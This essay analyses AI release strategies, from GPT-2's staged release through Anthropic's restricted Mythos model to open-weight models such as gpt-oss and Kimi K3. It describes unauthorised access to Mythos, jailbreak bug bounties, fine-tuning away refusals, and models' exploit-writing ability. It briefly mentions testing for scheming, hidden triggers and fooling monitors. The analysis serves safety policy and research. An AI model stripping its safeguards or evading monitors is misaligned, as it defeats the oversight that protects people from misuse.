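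Under that policy, anyone could download steadily larger versions. The February version had 124 million weights. OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. It spaced out the releases to give itself time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

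Four academic groups studied the model in the meantime, including the version that OpenAI had not yet released. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. This result made OpenAI more cautious in August. The Cornell researchers then had people rate the text from each size of model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model's gain over the 774-million version was so small that OpenAI counted it as a reason to release the full model.

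The other results were less comforting. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose machines wrote 1% of a million posts and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts that people wrote.

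By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version five times as large. Several developers followed OpenAI in holding back their largest models, but Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University trained their own 1.5-billion-weight version and posted the weights before OpenAI posted its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they described how they did this and pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is difficult to replicate.

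Larger language models were already public by November 2019, but OpenAI kept to its release schedule for GPT-2 because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the staging explains little of that, since a determined propagandist could have used the Brown University replication. The nine months of staged release led to some useful research but provided very little protection.

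### Keeping hold of the tool

At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI published weights that people could download to their own machines. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and gave access only to users it had approved. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses GPT-3 as an early example of structured access.

Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can publish the file, which hands over the information, or let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the information doesn't work well as a compromise. In 2019 Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't get it to reply or found substitute code online and had a complete chatbot.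 Publishing partial information also can't restrict people to good uses or stop them from passing the information on.

Lending the tool requires two sets of controls:

- **Use controls** govern who may use the model and for what. The developer can build some into the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, and put others into the procedure for getting an account.
- **Modification and reproduction controls** stop users from retraining the model, or building their own version, without those limits.

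On a hosted service, the developer can also withdraw a single ability that turns out to be harmful. An obvious objection is that the developer ends up with all this power. Shevlane replies that the developer could hand decisions about access to someone else, or that a government could regulate those decisions.

### Claude Mythos, from February to June

The fullest test of limited access so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public mainly because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training worried the company enough to add a new step, a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February. The same document describes reckless actions by early internal versions, so 24 hours was evidently too short to find every problem.

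The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a searchable public data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. The company's web publishing software made uploads public by default, and Anthropic blamed human error. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other at cyberattack and defence, and laid out a plan to give defenders a head start. The model itself did not leak, but Anthropic then confirmed that it existed and that a few early customers were already trying it.

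Anthropic opened the limited-access stage on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted their use of the model to security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this.

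*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group outside the programme guessed where Anthropic hosted the model and got in on the first day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had information from an earlier breach at another company. Two weeks later they were still using the model, though apparently not for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for the article, was unsurprised, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

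Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It sold one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, for Glasswing's members, had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5, for everyone else, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

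These are Shevlane's controls applied to a commercial product, and they have drawbacks for ordinary users. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests, and at first it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so working biologists could not use the newer one for much of their work. Business customers also had to accept the new retention rule.

The strength of the safeguards is harder to judge. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a contest with rewards for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed sufficiently robust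 safeguards. The last results may have arrived during that week, but from the outside it is difficult to reconcile that statement with the launch.

A host can also withdraw a model after launch. Anthropic suspended both forms of Fable after a US government directive and later restored them. Nobody could have withdrawn GPT-2 this way once its weights were public.

### Finding is faster than fixing

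Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

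Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the report, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real, with 1,094 confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

So the limit was now the number of people able to confirm a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it, rather than the supply of discoveries. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. The flaws may differ in severity,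 but the comparison suggests that owning the code matters more than having the best model.

In May, Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days to patch a flaw before it becomes public. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) lists 5,087 reported flaws of all severities as of 2 November, with 629 known fixes, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. Even so, most of the open-source flaws it had reported apparently remained unpatched five months after the public release.

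### Who was left out

The first group consisted largely of big American technology companies, and Anthropic later acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications had been poorly represented. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those sectors, but each had to meet security requirements before it could start. Fable was released to the public a week later, so a water company in the second group had at most seven days with the model before then. That was little head start, although Fable's classifiers made this less worrying by reducing what an attacker could do with it.

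Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. Small companies, which Lindner expected AI-driven attacks to hurt most, were mostly not included.

An invitation did not guarantee access either. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, signed a contract through the Linux Foundation and waited weeks. In the end, someone else ran Mythos on curl's code and sent the developer a report.

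The more people have access to a model, the more likely it is that somebody unsuitable gets it. Lindner made this point about the break-in, and it also applies to the suggestion that Anthropic should have let more people in. A programme large enough to protect most defenders would have been hard to distinguish from a public release with vetting, which is roughly what Anthropic ended up with. In October it opened a three-tier scheme through which security professionals can apply for looser safeguards.

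### Caution or marketing?

Critics doubted from the start that Mythos was dangerous enough to justify limiting access to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

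The curl report supports the sceptics. Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug, and one a low-severity vulnerability. Other AI tools had already led to two or three hundred fixes in the months before. But this was a single scan, and curl is among the most thoroughly tested programs, so there may not have been much left to find.

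Mozilla's and the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest the opposite. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. I would not call that finding marketing material, even if Anthropic quoted it.

The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Schneier's complaint and the curl report are about finding flaws, which Anthropic agrees many public models can do. The case for holding Mythos back rested more on exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that in tests the model reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a demonstration attack on the first attempt 83.1% of the time. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's decision, which was based on a specific harm, with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2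 as a general precaution, without knowing what harm it might do.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying the public release of Mythos could be a mistake even if the model is dangerous. The figures on fixes give mixed support to its point that an earlier release lets more defenders prepare. The extra weeks before release helped Mozilla a lot, because it could repair its own browser. They helped users of open-source software much less, because finding more flaws sooner did not give maintainers more working hours to fix them. A longer delay would have helped those users only if someone had also paid for the repairs.

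### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI was doing something similar, despite Altman's remark. In February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. On the day Glasswing launched, Axios cited an unnamed source as saying that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos and would offer it only to a few companies, through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

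OpenAI's scheme was already running when the new model was ready, whereas Anthropic assembled a group of partners around one model and later moved to a standing application scheme. A standing scheme allows vetting to be done before access is urgently needed. There is no comparable public count of what OpenAI's users found and fixed, so it is unclear which arrangement protected more software.

Two competitors restricted access to similar models within weeks of each other. This is only weak evidence that the concern was genuine, because restricted access can be good publicity for both.

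### What a hosted model still gives away

Hosting protects the weights, but every answer leaves the building. Rivals can use those answers for distillation.

The best evidence that distillation can work well comes from DeepSeek-R1. Models that other developers trained on R1's reasoning matched one of DeepSeek's own small models. Anthropic alleges that three laboratories distilled Claude, and that the number of exchanges they collected was 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. If so, and if the exchanges were of similar quality, the laboratories had enough material for a serious attempt.

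That proviso matters because R1's imitators could read its full reasoning, which the host of a closed model can hide. A student model trained on final answers alone has less to learn from. The R1 results also concern small models catching up with their teacher on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about whether a large rival could acquire Mythos's skill at long, multi-step attacks.

There is no good public estimate of how many months distillation saves in developing frontier models. To get one, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher model's answers, and publish the difference. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts measures how much effort the accused laboratories put into distillation, which may not have helped them much. Anthropic also competes with those laboratories.

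Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier to detect distillation. Requests that it flags go to Opus 4.8, so a distiller who gets caught still receives answers from a strong model, though not the strongest. Restricting a model to about 50 vetted organisations is a much better defence because it makes mass collection through thousands of false accounts nearly impossible.

Limited access does not hide what is possible. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test scores and examples of its attacks, so every rival learned that such a model could exist. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that competitors would have similar models in six to 18 months and that the security industry needed to know. OpenAI was evidently close, so the news probably mattered more to companies further behind.

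### What outside researchers can study

With hosted access, researchers can measure how often a model deceives users and try to break its safeguards, but they usually cannot study its internal workings. Anthropic let outside groups, including government bodies, test Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

For the Mythos system card, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity for signs that it knew it was being tested but didn't say so. Outsiders who can only send text and read replies can't repeat that work, nor can they retrain the model to see which abilities its safety training has hidden rather than removed. GPT-2's academic partners had more freedom to do this kind of research. The University of Texas group, for example, studied how fine-tuning affected the detection of GPT-2's text.

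Safeguards also limit outside research. When a user asks Fable 5 a flagged biology question, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the public version is of little use for measuring the underlying model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Another limit is that if the host changes or withdraws a model, outside researchers can no longer rerun earlier experiments on it.

Developers choose some of these limits. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that they could let academics run interpretability tests on a private model and receive the results without the weights. METR's access to raw reasoning inside four companies is a partial step in that direction, but it covers one organisation under negotiated terms.

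Evaluators also need time before launch, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures on how much they have had. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person only spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. Companies that disclosed nothing are missing.

| Model and launch | Outside evaluator | Time for testing before launch |
|---|---|---|
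| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most serious risks. Only GPT-5's testing period comes near that. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop in the little time it had.

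A limited release can ease this problem. Outsiders had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 reached the public, far longer than any entry in the table. But access to an earlier version is a poor substitute for time to test the safeguards in the public release. Fable's safety depended on its new classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute had only a short time to attack them.

Evaluators depend on the developer for access and may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early, partly to remove that fear. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself in 2026, but has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

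## What changes once the model weights are public?

The controls in Anthropic's and OpenAI's access schemes all depend on the model staying on the developer's computers, so a developer that publishes the weights gives them up permanently. Anyone can then study the model, adapt it, and use it on private data without sending that data to a company. Whether publishing is worth it depends on what the model can do and which models people could already download.

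### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall or repair the copies people have downloaded. A host can fix a flaw in its model for every user at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications are built on a small number of open models, so an unfixed flaw in one model can cause trouble in every application built on it.

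The developer also stops seeing how people use the model, so it can't keep anything like Anthropic's 30-day traffic records. Some people use open models through hosting companies, which can choose to watch for abuse. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the condition doesn't cover internal use, and criminals ignore licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

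People can train away a public model's safeguards. Someone who runs the model privately can leave out classifiers like Fable's, leaving only the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. In its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Few people can retrain the largest models, but one capable team can do it and post the result for everyone else. Users also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's refusals.

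The most durable protection so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models given safeguards afterwards, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing documents. Filtering probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking, because dangerous biology often depends on specific laboratory findings that a developer can leave out, whereas training a model to program well also teaches it much of what a hacker needs.

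### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are a few months behind closed ones, according to the main estimates, which come from AISI and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the lag were years, the loss of control would matter less because defenders would have that time to prepare. *Open-weight models* gives Epoch's most recent figure, which is for cyber skills.

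| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter match |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of two recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of the best open model | 6 to 7 months |

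Epoch's general estimates use an index that combines many tests into one score. For the October 2025 figure, Epoch counted the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it, as in the comparison of o1 with R1. The average was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch rounds to three in its headline. The gap varied a lot within the period, and it closed for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

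For the May 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open model on each day since 1 January and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open model only had to come out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. The lag was four months by this test, and six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

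For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), a closed model released on 18 November 2025. On a strict reading, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind. But its confidence interval (148 to 159) overlaps so much with Gemini's (151 to 161) that the generous test would probably count K2.6 as having caught up.

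Epoch also measured the gap in points, and it averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover, another reason to think four months is on the low side. I wouldn't read much into the rise from three months to four, because the method changed and the older interval includes four.

AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. The best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI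 had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from early to mid-2025.

The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks, because AISI has only a few of these networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model that stalls on one may be limited more by its ability to handle long tasks than by its hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do a little better. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus, compared with $46 and $1.19 respectively with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

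The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its general ability similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, and its cyber skills similar to Opus 4.6's, from February 2026. That makes the lag six months in general ability and four in hacking, whereas Epoch's figures have hacking further behind. The evaluators used different tests, and Epoch's estimates are for different months, so differences of a month or two don't mean much.

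Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again. Moonshot released it as a hosted model on 16 July and has since published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the multi-step attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. The agencies had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the comparison. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

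An open model can be months behind and still be good enough to do damage. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking in October, was six or seven months behind. Epoch still found that it could write working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems using closed models, before everyone has access to an open model with the same capabilities. A few months is not long for that work. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported.

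### Why the true gap is larger

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that the evaluators could test. Epoch acknowledges that developers do not always release their best models, and that this makes the gap look smaller than it is.

Open models are further behind the models a lab uses internally than behind the ones it has released. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a comparable model. If an open model matched that public model four months after its release, people would say that open models were four months behind, but they would be seven and a half months behind what Anthropic was using internally. The gap between internal and public models may well have been larger by late 2026, if the employees who described the internal ones as far more powerful were right.

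Another source of error, according to Epoch, is that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Developers of open models also have unreleased models, which causes a slight error in the opposite direction. In August, for example, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it more widely through an API, and held back the weights until it had finished its safety evaluations.

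The gap between open-weight models and the models companies offer to the public probably matters more for a criminal's victims, because they can't defend themselves with a model that Anthropic keeps internal. The gap between open-weight and internal models matters more for the balance of power between laboratories and everyone else.

### The marginal-risk argument

Much of the case for publishing weights rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with the alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that people should judge open models by this measure, counting existing closed models, ordinary software and the internet as alternatives.

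Kapoor and colleagues assess the risk that open models add by asking six questions: what the threat is, how large it would be without open models, what defences already exist, what evidence there is that open models add to the threat, how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and what assumptions the answers depend on. They found that much earlier research had skipped some of these questions, which helps explain why it disagreed so much. In 2024 they thought that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal to the risk from fake sexual images of real people. They made the assessment of software flaws two years before Mythos, and it would need redoing now.

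Comparing a model with freely available rivals is useful because a list of frightening things it can do isn't an argument against releasing it if a free rival can do them as well. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

The argument's weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer compares its own model. Many small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one, even if no single developer does anything that looks reckless. If each release makes some kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous release did, the attack is 63% more likely to succeed after ten releases.

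Epoch's index shows a similar pattern in ability. Alibaba's Qwen3, an open model from July 2025, scored 145.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. No step was larger than 3.4 points, and the confidence interval around each score is about ten points wide. Each developer could truthfully have said that its model was not clearly better than the best existing open model. Together, the releases raised the top open score by almost six points in nine months, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. General ability is only a rough guide to danger, but small gains in hacking or biology can add up in the same way.

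One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date, or to set an absolute limit on what a model may help people do. Tse and colleagues recommend a weaker version of this, in which developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a substitute for an open model. A closed model may be just as able to help with a cyberattack, but its classifiers, account checks and logs make it a poor substitute for an open model without them. A developer who says "GPT-5.5 can already do this" is comparing abilities and leaving out those controls.

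### OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release, citing safety. Because anyone with the weights could remove the models' refusals, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They produced versions of the model that no longer refused requests, and used reinforcement learning to make them as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges in which a model has to break into a system. They compared the resulting models with other open models and with OpenAI's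 closed model o3.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for both biology and hacking. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological ability slightly, but not substantially. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model.

This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals. OpenAI has some of the best training staff and tools in the world, so few attackers could have done more with the model that summer. But the weights will still be available when training methods and tools have improved, and nobody can make the release decision again then. The test also covered only two fields, using tasks that stood in for real attacks. OpenAI found a possible small increase in biological ability, which is the kind of step that passes a marginal-risk test and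 adds up over several releases.

The choice to release gpt-oss was also fairly easy because it was well behind o3 and GPT-5. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 147.3 for o3 and 150.0 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later as a hosted model. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biology and added safeguards. It is not yet known what OpenAI would do with an open model that failed the test.

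### Thinking Machines' Inkling

A year later Thinking Machines, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the decision. Neither model was at the frontier, so the company asked whether they added material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether harmful skills would be easier to use because the models could handle images and sound or were easy to customise.

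The company tested the models itself on dangerous knowledge, misuse through software tools, and harmful requests in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons knowledge and hacking ability, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

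To test the worst case, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the tests for dangerous abilities. The altered versions had results comparable to those of existing open models.

This test is weaker than OpenAI's, at least as Thinking Machines describes it. Thinking Machines only removed the models' refusals, while OpenAI also trained its model to be better at the harmful task. The Thinking Machines test could therefore have missed any ability in biology that Inkling would show only after more training. The post also doesn't give scores or name the open models used for comparison, so readers can't tell whether "comparable" means slightly worse or slightly better. The conclusion is still plausible, because several open models at least as strong were already available by then.

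The company admits that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. A developer whose model is stronger than any other open-weight model can't argue that people can already download an equally strong one, which was the main argument for releasing Inkling.

### Levels between closed and open

Thinking Machines wants future releases to widen access in stages, starting with a hosted model for selected users, then monitored public access, and then the weights, but only if the evidence supports releasing them. It also proposes a stage of hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the company's computers. This gives people much of what they want from open weights, while the company can still monitor them and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a product called Tinker, so the proposal suits its business.

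Özcan and colleagues propose tying a model's level of openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. Government safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness.

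One argument for common standards is that developers currently set different thresholds for restricting a model. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests don't measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody had checked them against the same threshold.

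Tse and colleagues propose three risk zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model maliciously, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should use staged or restricted release. In the red zone, it should suspend release. The same skill puts an open model in a higher-risk zone than a hosted one, because the developer loses its other controls. Z.AI, a leading open-weight developer, co-wrote the framework, so it helped write rules for its own models. The framework cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow. Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, saw the delay in that release as a sign of the tension between open access and the risk that attackers would repurpose the model.

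Restricted downloads have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Comparing restricted downloads to UK Biobank is probably too optimistic, because medical researchers have less reason to leak patient data than an enthusiast has to leak a popular model. Sandboxes and hosted fine-tuning avoid such leaks because users never receive the weights.

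### What safety researchers gain

Open weights remove most of the limits that hosted access puts on outside research. By looking inside open models, researchers found that refusal training is shallow. For instance, it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Auditors can test what a model could do if someone modified it, without asking the developer's permission or risking their access. Anyone can also repeat an old experiment on the same model. AISI has a team whose work depends partly on access to weights.

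Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". That seems right in late 2026, since the strongest open models are Chinese.

Much safety research doesn't need the best model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The laboratory would distil the large model into the analog, which would have a similar architecture, the same training data and 0.5% to 5% as many weights. Outsiders would develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could then apply them to the large model.

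The proposal depends on methods developed on one model also working on others. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden trigger into a model with 0.5 billion weights and suppressed it with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion weights worked about as well in a model with 8 billion as vectors made directly for it.

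These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size is a factor of eight. An analog at 5% of the original's size is 20 times smaller, and one at 0.5% is 200 times smaller. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that large models may do things that small ones don't and that the research is early. I would least expect a small analog to show the behaviours that worry people most in 2026, such as reasoning without writing it down or fooling a monitor during a long task.

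The price also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put the total at $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion weights, including $70,053 for 5,700 processor-hours of training. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5,700 hours of uninterrupted processing comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. According to Epoch, Meta used about 60 times as many, 1.2 × 10²⁴, to train Llama 3.1-8B, a model of the same size. Training on the same data as a frontier model could therefore cost several million dollars. The proposal would remain affordable, since that is only 1% or 2% of the cost of a $300 million training run.

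A more serious problem is that the analog would help competitors. Upadhyay and colleagues say laboratories would keep their secret methods, but they also want each analog to come with training scripts or equivalent documentation. As with R1, the missing details of a method can be more useful to a rival than the weights. A laboratory could comply with the mandate on weights and still object strongly to publishing the scripts.

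Different kinds of safety work need different access to model weights. Researchers can develop and compare interpretability tools on small or older open models, and anyone can repeat their experiments. Auditing a particular frontier model requires that model's weights, but only the auditors need access, which a laboratory could provide on its premises. Public frontier weights are most useful for letting many independent groups study behaviour that appears only in the strongest models. Even for that work, researchers already have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are several months behind the frontier. If the next open model adds little risk because similar models are already public, it also adds little research benefit for the same reason.

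### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made the public release of model weights a political issue. Its performance came close to that of American frontier models, which alarmed people in Silicon Valley, and parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

The Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer can't revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse once the weights are public. OpenAI said it saw open models as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework it did not spell out. Both companies also objected to distillation, a technique that American officials accused Chinese companies of using to copy American models.

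Critics thought the companies were protecting their sales. Some, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that make it harder for competitors to release anything. Advocates of open models also feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on models built without it.

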